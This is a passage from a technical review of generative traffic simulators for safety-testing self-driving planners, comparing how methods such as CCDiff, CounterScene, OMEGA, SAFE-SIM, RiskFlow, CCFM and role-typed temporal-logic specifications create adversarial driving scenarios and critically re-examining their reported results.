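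These figures probably make the independent baseline look better than it is, because they cover only the predicted scene closest to what really happened. In the merge example, all four combinations fit among the six predictions, so the closest one is always coherent, but a simulator has to run whichever scene it draws, even an incoherent one.

### How joint denoising links the vehicles

In joint generation, one sample contains the futures of all the vehicles, and the network removes the noise from them together. Let 1 stand for going first and −1 for waiting, so that real traffic contains only (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Suppose a half-finished sample at noise level σ = 1 has x_A = 0.5 and x_B = 0.3, which means that both cars lean towards going. The ideal denoised estimates are

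separately: tanh(x_A/σ²) = 0.46 and tanh(x_B/σ²) = 0.29

jointly: tanh((x_A − x_B)/σ²) = 0.20 and −0.20

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Separate denoising sends both cars into the merge. The joint estimates always have opposite signs, and A's small lead usually grows until A goes and B waits.

For this to work, A's half-finished plan has to influence B's estimate. Most networks do this through *attention*. The network computes a query vector q for each vehicle and a key vector k for every other vehicle, and gives vehicle j the weight

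w_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

in its estimate for vehicle i. Here d is the length of the vectors, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The car at the merge can therefore give its rival a large weight and a lorry 80 m behind almost none. Attention to the vehicles' past movements is not enough, since both orders are compatible with the same past. The network also has to compare their noisy futures.

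A model can also make vehicles react to one another one time step at a time. The model in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) draws the next movements of eight road users independently, but bases each draw on what all eight have done so far. Two cars may both pull away in the first step, and the model can then make one of them stop in the second. Drawing the movements independently is harmless if the steps are short, because the cars move little before the model can correct them. A car accelerating from rest at 2 m/s² covers 25 cm in half a second, but 25 m in five seconds.

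### What repeated re-planning adds

Joint generation cannot coordinate the traffic with the ego vehicle, because the planner controls the ego vehicle. The generator may sample a scene in which the ego vehicle waits and car B goes. If the planner sends the ego vehicle forward anyway, both cars enter the merge at the same time, just as they can when their motions are sampled independently. The generator can correct this only in the next planning cycle, when it starts from the ego vehicle's actual position.

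*Causal Composition Diffusion Model for Closed-loop Traffic Generation* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how often to re-plan. Its supplement compares six generators, including the paper's own model, CCDiff, at different re-planning intervals. CCDiff's off-road rate was 1.0% when it re-planned every half second, 2.9% at every second and 10.5% at every five seconds. The rate for CTG, the earlier guided diffusion model, rose from 1.1% to 10.7%. At five seconds all six generators were between 9.4% and 12.2%, so the interval affected off-road rates far more than the choice of model did. The collision rates are less informative about how vehicles react to one another, because the tests deliberately steered vehicles towards collisions.

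### How small errors build up

Re-planning also feeds the model's own mistakes back into it. Suppose each cycle puts a car 5 cm to one side of where a real driver would be. After the 40 cycles of a 20-second rollout, the total depends on how the errors combine:

- If they fall randomly to the left and right, the car is typically 0.05 × √40 ≈ 0.3 m off.
- If they all fall on the same side, it is 2 m off.
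- If every cycle also enlarges the existing offset by 10%, it is 0.05 × (1.1⁴⁰ − 1) / 0.1 ≈ 22 m off.

The last case can arise because recordings rarely show a car a metre out of its lane. Once a simulated car is that far out, the model has few training examples of how to bring it back, and its next prediction may be worse.

*CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for each second of a rollout, with vehicles on average 0.17 m from their recorded positions after one second and 6.15 m after ten. Not all of this difference is error, since a driver could reasonably have acted differently and the method deliberately steers one car. The off-road rate, which is easier to interpret, rose from 0.2% to 2.3%.

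### CCDiff: steering only the vehicles that matter

A generator that pushes every vehicle towards a crash makes most of them drive strangely for no benefit. For some vehicles, the gradient that makes a collision more likely opposes the gradient towards normal driving, so CCDiff steers only a few vehicles.

1. The network computes attention weights between all vehicles. The program keeps a weight only if the pair's time-to-collision is at most three seconds, and sets the rest to zero.
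2. Starting from each vehicle in turn, the program gathers a group whose members are all linked to one another and adds up their weights. Vehicles with the highest totals rank first.
3. The top K vehicles receive guidance towards a collision. The others follow the learned model and respond at the next cycle.

Lin and colleagues tested this on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, with three seconds of history and ten seconds of generated traffic. Their headline scores rescale every result between the best and worst method, which makes small differences look large. In the raw results for five steered vehicles, re-planned every half second, CCDiff produced a collision in 46% of scenes and CTG in 42%, with almost equal off-road rates. CCDiff's vehicles finished 6.6 m from their recorded positions on average, and CTG's 7.4 m. STRIVE caused collisions in 53% of scenes, but its off-road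 rate was 7.5% and its final error 13 m. With only 100 scenes, the four-point gap in collision rate between CCDiff and CTG could easily be chance. The collisions can also involve any two vehicles, so many may not have threatened the ego vehicle.

The ranking had a larger effect. The collision rate fell from 46% to 37% when Lin and colleagues replaced the original ranking with one based on distance, and to 31% when they used a human ranking. More vehicles also went off the road with both alternatives.

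The method never changes one vehicle's behaviour to see whether another responds, although Lin and colleagues call its ranking causal. Attention weights describe what the network uses for its predictions, and the three-second limit is a rule of thumb. In support of the method, the number of linked groups in a scene had a correlation of 0.49 with collisions, compared with 0.01 when the links depended on distance. The supplement labels these figures R², but the accompanying p-values fit ordinary correlations over 100 scenes. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their causal reasoning depends on tuning and is hard to evaluate directly.

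### CounterScene: changing one driver's behaviour

CounterScene starts from a recorded scene that ended safely and looks for the vehicle whose behaviour kept it safe, such as a car that waited at a side road. CounterScene then generates what could have happened if that car had not waited.

To find the vehicle, the program compares the ego vehicle's recorded path with every other path and finds where the two come closest, even if the vehicles passed there at different times. For crossing paths, the danger score is

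(relative speed) / (difference in arrival time + 0.5)

A car that crosses 1.5 seconds after the ego vehicle at a relative speed of 10 m/s scores 5, while one that crosses 3.5 seconds after the ego vehicle at 14 m/s scores 3.5, so the program picks the first. The program considers cars in the same lane only if no crossing car qualifies. To score them, it divides the relative speed by the minimum distance plus one metre instead of using the time gap.

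Guidance then pulls the chosen car towards the point of closest approach and shrinks the difference in arrival times to

Δt′ = Δt · (1 − p), once p reaches 0.5

where p runs from 0 to 1. A gap of 1.5 seconds becomes 0.3 seconds at p = 0.8. The learned model still drives all the other vehicles.

Jing and colleagues also used 100 nuScenes scenes, and for every method they kept the most dangerous of 16 rollouts. Averaged over horizons of eight to ten seconds, CounterScene caused the ego vehicle to collide in 22.7% of scenes, against 12.3% for CCDiff. It also stayed slightly closer to the recorded paths, with an average deviation of 1.88 m against 2.09 m. Jing and colleagues call CCDiff the strongest baseline, but STRIVE caused more collisions than CCDiff, at 15.3%, with a larger deviation of 2.72 m. On nuPlan, without retraining, CounterScene and CCDiff both had a collision rate of 40.2% at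 seven seconds, and CCDiff had more collisions at three and five seconds. CounterScene stayed closer to the recordings throughout.

To test the choice of vehicle separately, Jing and colleagues kept the generator and guidance fixed and changed only the selection rule:

| Selection rule | Collisions | Average distance from recorded paths |
|---|---|---|
| CounterScene | 11.0% | 0.72 m |
| Random | 10.0% | 1.02 m |
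| Nearest by distance | 9.5% | 1.00 m |
| CCDiff's TTC rule | 8.0% | 1.04 m |

Choosing the right car made the traffic noticeably more faithful to the recordings but hardly more dangerous. CCDiff's rule did worse here than choosing a car at random, although it clearly beat choosing by distance in Lin and colleagues' test, so its advantage may depend on the generator or on steering several cars at once. Timing affected danger more. Removing the shrinking arrival gap lowered CounterScene's collision rate from 11.0% to 7.5%.

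CounterScene's advantage grows over the rollout, which Jing and colleagues interpret as danger emerging naturally from the interaction. A simpler explanation may be that the steering gets stronger during the run. Its strength depends on p, which the main text defines as progress through denoising and the appendix defines as progress through the rollout. If the appendix is right, the steering becomes 15 times stronger between the start and end of a run. The tables also give two different collision rates for the full method at ten seconds, 26% and 32%.

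CounterScene addresses causal questions such as "What if this driver had not waited?" more directly than CCDiff because it changes one driver's behaviour. But it selects that driver with a formula and does not check whether changing someone else's behaviour would have had a larger effect. The selection also requires the scene's recorded future, so CounterScene cannot be applied to a generated scene without modification.

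### OMEGA's game between the adversary and the ego vehicle

CCDiff and CounterScene steer vehicles towards a collision without working out how the ego vehicle will try to avoid it. The adversarial version of OMEGA does this at every denoising step, using the sampler that limits how far each correction can move a vehicle from the model's proposal. Li and colleagues set up two linked problems:

- The ego vehicle's plan x_e maximises J_e, which rewards smooth driving and closeness to the proposal, subject to the rules and to avoiding the adversary.
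- The adversary's plan x_a maximises J_a − αJ_e, where J_a rewards the same qualities in its own driving and α sets its aggressiveness.

The adversary therefore scores highest when it drives plausibly and leaves the ego vehicle no comfortable way to escape. Both vehicles' plans must stay close to what the model proposed, so neither vehicle can swerve across a central reservation.

The program solves the two problems alternately, updating each plan in response to the other. It also estimates how the ego vehicle's best achievable score J_e* would change if the adversary moved:

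dJ_e*/dx_a ≈ −μ · ∂γ/∂x_a

The avoidance rule is γ ≤ 0, and μ measures how strongly this rule constrains the ego vehicle. For example, suppose the ego vehicle's target is 20 m down the road in two seconds, and its score is −(x_e − 20)²/2. The adversary will merge at position a, and the ego vehicle must stay at least 5 m behind it, so γ = x_e + 5 − a.

If a = 30, the rule does not lower the ego vehicle's score, so μ is zero and a small move by the adversary makes no difference. If a = 22, the ego vehicle can get only to 17 m, its score falls to −4.5, and μ is 3. The formula predicts that the ego vehicle's score will fall by another 3 points if the adversary merges one metre further back, and the exact drop is 3.5. The adversary therefore moves back as far as its own limits allow.

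Because the formula gives no direction while μ is zero, Li and colleagues start the adversary on a route that crosses the area ahead that the ego vehicle is responsible for. The avoidance rule applies only in that area, so the adversary gains nothing by ramming the ego vehicle from behind.

They compared OMEGA with three other ways of making the same Nexus generator adversarial. The first column gives the share of frames in which the ego vehicle's TTC was below three seconds:

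| Source of scenes | TTC under 3 s | TTC under 1 s | Scenes with a vehicle off the road | Scenes with feasible motion | Scenes with a crash not the ego vehicle's fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 81.2% | 1.0% |
| Nexus trained on adversarial data | 7.2% | 3.2% | 39.8% | 87.1% | 9.9% |
| Nexus with a collision point as its goal | 8.7% | 3.5% | 45.1% | 45.2% | 11.0% |
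| Nexus with CTG guidance | 8.7% | 3.5% | 26.8% | 85.6% | 7.1% |
| OMEGA | 11.6% | 3.5% | 15.8% | 89.0% | 5.4% |

The fivefold increase that Li and colleagues report, from 2.2% to 11.6%, is relative to recorded driving, which contains no adversary. OMEGA produced about a third more such frames than the best alternative generator, but no more frames with a TTC below one second. Its clearer advantage is that it sent fewer vehicles off the road and produced fewer crashes that were not the ego vehicle's fault.

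Li and colleagues say that overall realism was maintained, but the last three columns mostly measure physical validity. For ordinary scenes, they also scored how closely the distributions of speeds, gaps and lane positions matched recordings, but they give no such scores for the adversarial ones. Their plots comparing the ego vehicle's motion in adversarial scenes with recordings show that it tends to drive more slowly in those scenes and that its acceleration and jerk vary more, while its turning rates are similar. The off-road rate in the adversarial scenes was about 1.5 times the 10.4% for OMEGA's ordinary scenes.

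### When the planner does not respond as predicted

The ego vehicle's behaviour in this game is predicted from how people drive. A planner under test may brake later, brake earlier or steer instead. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 13 m/s. The predicted version reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², stopping in about 21 m. The real planner reacts after a full second and brakes at 4 m/s², stopping in about 34 m. The real planner would therefore hit an adversary that pulls out and stops 25 m ahead. But the predicted ego vehicle would stop in time, so the optimiser may reject that scenario and search for one with a shorter gap. If the planner steers around obstacles instead, an adversary positioned to defeat braking may never become dangerous, and the run counts as a pass.

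Li and colleagues partly address this by giving the game the planner's intended path, with a little noise. They tested three simple planners. The share of scenes with a crash that was the ego vehicle's fault rose from 0.02% to 19.5% with a planner that replays the recorded drive, and from 8.0% to 17.3% with one that keeps a constant velocity. Neither can brake for the adversary. The third planner, the Intelligent Driver Model, reacts to the vehicle ahead. These tests show that OMEGA can exploit a known path, but they are much weaker evidence that it can exploit a planner that changes its path in response.

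Jing and colleagues name no separate planner, so CounterScene's generator presumably drove the ego vehicle too. If so, the reported collision rates describe crashes between two simulated human drivers.

Running the actual planner in a closed loop limits the effect of a wrong prediction. A half-second cycle like CCFM's soon updates the generator with what the planner did, but the generator may still predict the wrong response to the next move. OMEGA's optimisation is currently too slow for such a cycle.

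### Video simulators with reacting traffic

All the generators described so far output positions and speeds, which are enough to test a planner. Testing the complete driving software also requires camera images. A *world model* generates these as video, given how the ego vehicle moves. Many such models also need the other vehicles' future paths as input. Vehicles that follow recorded paths cannot react to the ego vehicle, so a separate traffic model must generate paths that respond realistically to it.

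Seo, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *BirdDreams*, trained a model that predicts the traffic itself. From one camera image, it generates two synchronised videos, one from the driver's viewpoint and one showing the road from above as simple coloured shapes. Movement is easier to learn from above because cars rarely hide one another and a given number of pixels always represents the same distance. Attention links the two videos throughout denoising, so vehicle positions in the overhead video can guide the driver's view, and details such as traffic lights in the driver's view can guide the overhead video.

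The user supplies the ego vehicle's path. The program shifts and rotates the latest top-down view to show how the scene would look if only the ego vehicle moved, and the model then generates the movement of the rest of the traffic.

The model generates video in short chunks, each based on earlier ones, so errors can build up here too. Seo and colleagues reduce this buildup by training the model on imperfect histories. They add noise to real chunks, have the model clean up each one in a single step, and train it to predict the real continuation from the flawed result, so that it learns to recover from mistakes like its own.

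In examples from BirdDreams, a following car slows after the ego vehicle cuts in, and a crossing car stops when the ego vehicle fails to yield. In a wider test, 25 people compared videos from BirdDreams with videos from a version of NVIDIA's OmniDreams that generates only the camera view. Both models received a road map, and the ego vehicle departed from its recorded path in every video. Across 375 comparisons, participants found the traffic in BirdDreams more realistic 57% of the time and preferred OmniDreams 24% of the time.

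The reasons participants gave for their preferences are less favourable to BirdDreams' reactions. Participants marked faults only in the video they liked less. They marked a missing reaction in BirdDreams in 11% of all comparisons and in OmniDreams in 19%. But BirdDreams lost far fewer comparisons, so its 11% is nearly half of its losses, while OmniDreams' 19% is only a third. BirdDreams improved much more clearly on impossible motion, such as cars vanishing or sliding, which participants marked in 9% of all comparisons, against 27% for OmniDreams.

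BirdDreams also follows the requested path only roughly. On one of the two test sets, the ego path reconstructed from its video was on average 3.8 m from the path reconstructed from the real video, compared with 5.9 m for OmniDreams. Some of this error may come from the reconstruction, but 3.8 m is more than a lane's width, and a planner would receive images from the wrong place. Seo and colleagues tested the model with paths fixed in advance and have not yet connected it to a planner that chooses its next move from the generated video.

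## Steering a vehicle into a dangerous encounter

An engineer can give a generator a quantity to minimise, the geometry of a particular crash, a formula in temporal logic, or examples of dangerous driving. These approaches differ in how precisely they specify the hazard and how often it occurs in the generated scenarios.

### Pulling the adversary towards the ego vehicle

AdvSim (2021) searched by trial and error for small changes to recorded motion that would make the driving software fail. KING (2022) instead backpropagated gradients through a differentiable bicycle model to calculate how to change each control. Neither used a learned model of traffic to keep the scenarios plausible.

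Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, in *Safe-Sim* (2024), put the same kind of pull into a diffusion model. Their system, SAFE-SIM, generates accelerations and turning rates for every agent and guides the denoised estimate, with the gradient passing through the network. The objective to minimise is

J = ρ · (J_coll + J_v + J_ttc) + J_route + J_Gauss

The weight ρ is positive for the adversary and switches the first three terms off for everyone else. The main one adds up the distance d(t) between the adversary and the ego vehicle over the planned future:

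J_coll = Σ d(t)

The paper prints a minus sign in front of this sum, but with its own update rule that would drive the cars apart. J_v controls the relative speed, and J_ttc rewards a short time-to-collision:

J_ttc = −Σ exp(−t_c² / 2λ_t − d_c² / 2λ_d)

where t_c is the time-to-collision and d_c the distance to that collision. With λ_t = 1 and d_c = 0, a collision one second away contributes −0.61 and one three seconds away only −0.01. J_ttc therefore has little effect until the cars are close, while J_coll pulls equally hard at any distance.

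The last two terms keep the traffic orderly. J_route penalises a vehicle for straying more than a margin d_m from its route:

J_route = Σ max(0, |d_n| − d_m)

where d_n is the sideways distance to the route. J_Gauss surrounds each simulated vehicle with a smooth repelling bump, which can be longer than it is wide, as a car is. It applies only between simulated agents, so the adversary can still hit the ego vehicle.

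The objective can keep the adversary on the road only if its terms are weighted correctly. Suppose the ego vehicle is on the far side of a grass verge. Each metre the adversary moves towards the ego vehicle lowers J_coll by 1 at that moment, and each metre it moves beyond the margin raises J_route by 1. If ρ is greater than 1, the collision term outweighs the route term, and only the learned traffic model can keep the adversary off the grass.

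An engineer can also choose the type of crash, using a method Chang and colleagues call partial diffusion. The program draws up a rough trajectory for the crash, such as a side collision, adds noise to it and starts the guided denoising from there. Adding more noise makes the result look more like the recorded traffic, but also takes it further from the rough trajectory, so the chosen crash may disappear.

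### RiskFlow: one network pass, then thirty corrections

SAFE-SIM needs many denoising steps for every plan. *RiskFlow* (June 2026) generates the plan in one step and adds the hazard afterwards.

Ordinary flow matching can't do this. On the road whose two lanes are equally popular, the lane centres are at 1 and −1 when sideways position is measured in units of 1.75 m. A sample that starts at 0.5 should end at 1, but the velocity field at the start averages over both lanes and equals −0.5, so a single full step puts the car at 0, on the centre line. RiskFlow uses MeanFlow, in which the network predicts the average velocity over the whole path. Here that is +0.5, so one step takes the car to its lane.

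Recordings don't contain average velocities, so the training relies on an identity:

v = u + (t − r) · du/dt

where v is the velocity at time t, u is the average velocity from t to r, and du/dt is the rate at which u changes along the path. RiskFlow limits du/dt to between −0.03 and 0.03, presumably to keep training stable. In the two-lane example, the average velocity differs from the initial velocity by 1.0, so the limit would remove almost the whole correction. A perfectly trained network would then put every car within 0.03 of the centre line. If the same happens with real traffic, RiskFlow's plans are close to an average of the possible futures. The paper does not report how much its samples vary, which would settle the question.

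After the network has run, the program improves the finished plan with 30 gradient updates. It minimises

50 · L_adv + L_map

Before the run, the program uses time-to-collision to choose which vehicles to steer. L_adv sums the distance from each steered vehicle to the nearest vehicle that is not steered. L_map checks a 10 by 10 grid of points on each steered vehicle and penalises those that are off the road. These updates act on the finished plan, so they need no further network evaluations and never apply a rule to a noisy sample.

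The updates may be too small to create much danger. The optimiser, Adam, changes each control value by about 0.001 per update, so 30 updates change it by about 0.03 in the model's internal units. If one unit were 1 m/s², an extra 0.03 m/s² of acceleration throughout the 5.2-second plan would move the car about 40 cm further.

The results are consistent with this. With five steered vehicles in 100 nuScenes scenes, the flow model produced:

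| Guidance | Scenes with a collision | Vehicle positions off the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 2.03% |
| Collision term only | 45% | 2.06% |
| Road term only | 44% | 0.89% |
| Both (RiskFlow) | 46% | 0.89% |

*RiskFlow* credits the collision term with strengthening the hazard, because adding it to the road term raised the collision rate from 44% to 46%, a difference of two scenes. But used alone, the collision term lowered the rate in all five settings tested. As in CCDiff's tests, the counts include collisions between any two vehicles. The model also produces a collision in half its scenes without being guided toward one, so it has a problem with ordinary traffic.

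RiskFlow succeeds more clearly on speed. On one graphics card, it completed the 100 scenes in 1.35 hours, compared with 2.77 hours for CTG and 6.25 for CCDiff. RiskFlow uses one network evaluation instead of CTG's 100, but it only halved CTG's time because it still has to run the 30 updates and the simulation. Its vehicles also ended closer to their recorded positions than those of a diffusion model with the same guidance (5.19 m against 6.59 m), although a model that predicts averages would also do well on that measure. The road term is still useful, because it more than halved off-road driving without retraining.

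### CCFM: choosing the adversary and the crash

SAFE-SIM and RiskFlow favor collisions but don't require them. CCFM (July 2026) sets conditions that the crash has to meet and projects the adversary's plan onto them. According to its abstract, the framework "guarantees precise collision control".

Every half second, the program scores each agent i for each of four crash types m (rear-end, side, cut-in and head-on) and picks the highest-scoring pair:

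S(i, m) = (reach + geometry + legality) / 3

- Reach is exp(−D²/50²), where D is the distance to the ego vehicle in metres.
- Geometry compares two cosines with typical values for the crash type. One is the cosine of the angle between the two headings, and the other is the cosine of the angle between the adversary's heading and the direction to the ego vehicle.
- Legality comes from a table. Two cars in the same lane get 0.95 for a rear-end crash and 0.05 for a cut-in.

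The typical value of the second cosine is 1 for all four types, so the selector always favors an adversary pointing at the ego vehicle. A car 10 m behind the ego vehicle in the same lane scores 0.97 for a rear-end crash. A car 10 m ahead and one lane to the left, which is well placed to cut in, scores 0.69 for a cut-in and 0.72 for a rear-end crash. If both cars are present, the selector picks the one behind.

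### CCFM's crash equations

The conditions apply at a target time between 0.5 and 1 second ahead, which the program estimates from the current positions and velocities. Three residuals measure how far the plan is from the chosen crash:

contact: h₁ = w₁ · max(0, ℓ + 10⁻⁶)

heading: h₂ = w₂ · g · max(0, d_min − d, d − d_max)²

severity: h₃ = w₃ · max(0, V_min − V)

Here ℓ is the distance between the points that should touch, d is the cosine of the angle between the headings, V is the closing speed, and the w's are weights. The factor g switches the heading rule on gradually. It is 0.5 when the cars are 10 m apart and 0.03 at 20 m. The targets depend on the crash type:

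| Crash type | Points that should touch | Angle between headings | Minimum closing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | Front of one car and rear of the other | 0–18° | 2 m/s |
| Side | Adversary and the ego vehicle's side | 80–100° | 1 m/s |
| Cut-in | Adversary's centre and the ego vehicle's front | 14–45° | 4 m/s |
| Head-on | Both fronts | 162–180° | 7 m/s |

For a rear-end crash, V is the adversary's speed minus the ego vehicle's, measured along the ego vehicle's heading. To satisfy the severity rule, the adversary must therefore be faster and hit the ego vehicle from behind. A car that brakes hard in front of the ego vehicle, the usual test of a planner's following distance, satisfies the contact rule but fails the severity rule.

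### Gauss–Newton projection and blending with noise

The adversary's controls a determine its path, and the path determines the three residuals h. To reduce them, the program computes the matrix M of derivatives of h with respect to the controls and takes a damped Gauss–Newton step:

a ← a − 0.8 · Mᵀ(MMᵀ + 0.0001·I)⁻¹ h

where I is the identity matrix. Without the 0.8 and the small damping term, this would be the smallest change to the controls that removes the residuals, assuming they respond in straight lines. For example, suppose the adversary is directly behind the ego vehicle and will be 1 m short of contact in one second. The smallest correction adds 3.2 m/s² of acceleration at first and tapers off to nothing by the end of the second, because early acceleration has more time to take effect. The factor 0.8 reduces the correction, so the step closes about 80 cm of the gap.

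The program projects after each of the 20 flow steps. A full correction early on would take the sample far from anything the network has seen, so Li and colleagues blend the projected controls with the initial noise a₀:

a(λ) = λ · a_proj + (1 − λ) · a₀

At λ = 0.05 the sample is nearly all noise, and at λ = 1 only the projected plan remains.

This formula makes sense if a_proj is a finished plan, but the printed algorithm projects the half-finished sample. At λ = 0.5 that sample is already half noise, and mixing it equally with the initial noise makes it three-quarters noise. The network was trained to start the last few steps from a sample that is half noise, so it now has more noise to remove. Extrapolating to the denoised estimate before projecting would avoid this.

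### Does CCFM guarantee the crash?

Li and colleagues ran 8-second simulations on nuScenes, with a planner that follows the lane map. They tested their flow model without guidance, with soft guidance in the style of SAFE-SIM and with projection, and compared these with SAFE-SIM itself:

| Method | Runs in which the adversary hit the ego vehicle | Runs with another agent off the road | Mean speed difference at impact |
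|---|---|---|---|
| Flow model, no guidance | 8.2% | 2.3% | 0.7 m/s |
| Flow model, soft guidance | 10.2% | 6.2% | 0.8 m/s |
| Flow model, projection (CCFM) | 46.4% | 5.4% | 2.8 m/s |
| SAFE-SIM | 25.8% | 5.0% | 0.8 m/s |

Projection clearly produces more crashes than soft guidance, but the jump from 10.2% to 46.4% exaggerates the advantage, since SAFE-SIM's own system reached 25.8%. On nuPlan, CCFM reached 83.1% and SAFE-SIM 42.1%, so a factor of about two is a fairer estimate.

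A method that guaranteed a crash would not miss it in more than half of the runs. There are several reasons why CCFM does:

- The planner reacts, so the ego vehicle may not be where CCFM predicted. With PDM, a planner that works harder to avoid collisions, the rate fell to 36.1%.
- Cars have limits. An adversary 4 m short of contact in one second would need an initial acceleration of about 12.6 m/s². The program cuts the controls back to permitted values after the projection, and the adversary then misses.
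- The projection is approximate, because one damped step leaves part of the error. The contact rule can't even reach zero, as no distance is less than minus a millionth of a metre, though a gap that small has no practical importance.

Li and colleagues concede much of this later in the paper, writing that a crash happens only if the evolving scene allows the constraint to be satisfied.

They also report that 84.3% of crashes were of the intended type. This figure leaves out runs without a crash, so the intended crash happened in about 39% of all runs. The selector also chooses the type, and it tends to choose whatever is easiest from the current positions. The published percentages for the individual types fit 204 crashes, of which 169 had a rear-end target. When the researchers fixed the type in advance, the match was much worse:

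| Requested type | Runs with a crash | Crashes of the requested type | Runs with the requested crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector's choice | 46.4% | 84.3% | 39.1% |
| Rear-end | 30.2% | 70.7% | 21.4% |
| Head-on | 27.7% | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Side | 31.4% | 14.5% | 4.6% |
| Cut-in | 40.0% | 4.6% | 1.8% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The test is harsh because a head-on crash is hardly possible in a scene with no oncoming traffic. Still, an engineer would need more than 5,000 runs to get 100 cut-in crashes.

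The heading and severity rules add little to the contact rule. With the contact rule alone, 51.6% of runs ended in a crash, and 82.1% of those crashes were of the intended type. Adding the other two rules raised the intended-type share by about two percentage points and the mean impact speed from 2.3 to 2.8 m/s, but lowered the crash rate by five points.

The increase in crashes came with some loss of realism. CCFM's adversary was on average 12.0 m from its recorded path, compared with 8.1 m for SAFE-SIM's, and it left the road in 10.0% of the runs that ended in a crash, compared with 8.7%. The off-road figures for other agents and the paper's main score for realistic acceleration both exclude the adversary. CCFM was also worse than SAFE-SIM on the acceleration score (0.78 against 0.63, where lower is better), so the projection apparently disturbs the surrounding traffic too.

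In half of CCFM's crashes, another vehicle hit the ego vehicle's rear, as expected from the selector and the severity rule. A planner can do little to avoid a car that speeds up from behind, and Li and colleagues did not check which crashes were avoidable.

### Writing the hazard as a formula

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a language for stating what a quantity has to do over time. A formula starts with a comparison, such as "the gap is under 2 m", and adds operators such as "always" and "eventually", each with a time interval. STL also gives each trajectory a score, called the *robustness*, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't.

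For example, suppose the gap between two cars is 6 m, then 3 m, then 1.5 m. The score of "the gap is under 2 m" at each moment is 2 minus the gap:

2 − 6 = −4, 2 − 3 = −1, 2 − 1.5 = 0.5

"Eventually" takes the largest of these values, because one success is enough, so "eventually under 2 m" scores 0.5. This means the formula would still hold if every gap were up to half a metre larger. "Always" takes the smallest value, so "always under 2 m" scores −4. "And" takes the lowest score among its parts, and "or" takes the highest.

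The score can serve as a guidance objective, and its sign can be used to test the finished scenario. With a weighted sum, engineers must write a separate test, and a sample can do well on the sum but still fail that test. CTG already guided its diffusion model with hand-written STL rules.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) add roles to the formulas in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. Their system generates the motion of both the ego vehicle and the adversary. If a rule requires the ego vehicle to stay clear of the adversary, an optimiser can therefore satisfy it by moving the adversary away, which removes the attack. To prevent this, each clause has an owner, which is the only vehicle the clause may move, and a list of the other vehicles it may depend on.

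Their specification for a car that brakes in front of the ego vehicle includes these clauses, in plain words:

- **The threat (owned by the adversary).** Starting between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scenario, the adversary brakes harder than 3.5 m/s² for a full second, and an ego vehicle that did not react would hit it.
- **The adversary's limits (owned by the adversary).** It stays within 0.8 m of the lane centre, on the road and more than 30 cm from other traffic.
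- **The onset.** The attack becomes observable when the adversary has braked harder than 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds.
- **The response (owned by the ego vehicle).** From 0.6 seconds after the onset, the ego vehicle stays more than 50 cm behind the adversary.

### From a description to a scenario

An engineer describes the hazard in ordinary language, and a language model drafts the clauses. A program then rejects clauses that move the wrong vehicle, let the ego vehicle respond before the attack is observable, or require impossible accelerations. It also rejects an attack that the original scene already contains. The program returns the errors to the language model, which has up to three attempts to fix them.

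The solver starts from a complete scene, called the seed, which may come from a diffusion model. It looks for the smallest change to the adversary's motion that satisfies the adversary's clauses, assuming the ego vehicle does not react. It then fixes the adversary's path and computes the ego vehicle's response. If a clause still fails after 300 gradient steps, the solver multiplies that clause's weight by four and tries again, for up to four rounds. If these rounds fail, it restarts from a library of 585 simple manoeuvres. Zeng and colleagues first tried to guide the diffusion model during sampling, but the next denoising step pulled the vehicles back towards ordinary driving. They now edit the finished sample, as RiskFlow does.

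In OMEGA, the adversary and the ego vehicle respond to each other in turn. Zeng and colleagues argue that an adversary optimised against a reacting ego vehicle ends up following that vehicle's reactions. When they solved for both vehicles' motion together in cut-in scenarios, the adversary collided with an ego vehicle that did not react in 41% of attempts, although the specification required only an unsafe gap. When they solved for the adversary's motion first, this happened in at most 1% of attempts.

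They tested cut-ins and braking on 400 cases from nuScenes and from CommonRoad, a benchmark for motion planners. Separately written checks had to confirm that the threat was real, that the ego vehicle could escape and that the adversary stayed on the road and clear of others:

| Method | Valid scenarios |
|---|---|
| Role-typed specification | 71% |
| Both vehicles solved together | 66% |
| Hand-written weighted sum, tuned for each hazard | 57% |
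| Clauses allowed to move either vehicle | 1% |

Without ownership (last row), the solver satisfied the ego vehicle's clauses by moving the adversary back to roughly where it had started.

The formulas can't guarantee a hazard either, but they reliably identify scenarios that contain one. The solver's own test accepted 204 of the 400 outputs, and 203 of those also passed the separate checks. The test was rather strict, rejecting 81 scenarios that passed the checks, but losing some valid scenarios matters little to an engineer who needs a clean set of test cases. Neither SAFE-SIM nor CCFM labels its outputs as accepted or rejected in this way.

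A scenario that satisfies the formula may still be easy for the ego vehicle. In the braking cases on nuScenes, the ego vehicle typically needed to slow by only 0.5 m/s² to avoid the crash, because the solver makes the smallest change that meets the specification. When Zeng and colleagues also specified that the adversary must brake to a halt, with a stopping distance that required the ego vehicle to brake at more than 4 m/s², the typical deceleration needed rose to 2.0 m/s². The number of valid scenarios fell from 73 to 64 out of 100. One learned planner, Flow Planner, failed in 42% of those 64 scenarios, compared with 13% of the easier versions of the same cases.

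### How well language models write the specifications

Zeng and colleagues wrote the specifications for those 400 cases themselves. When language models drafted specifications for a wider range of hazards, only 152 of 698 attempts (22%) produced a valid scenario. The usual alternative, having the language model write the objective as program code, produced 100 valid scenarios in 698 attempts. Specifications did better with five of the six language models. However, in the comparison that Zeng and colleagues had chosen in advance, the advantage was four percentage points, with an uncertainty range from −8 to +14, so it could be zero. The two pipelines also use different solvers, so any advantage may not be due entirely to the logic.

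The automatic check rejected 111 of the first drafts. Those drafts produced three valid scenarios when run unchanged and 15 after repair, so the check was useful.

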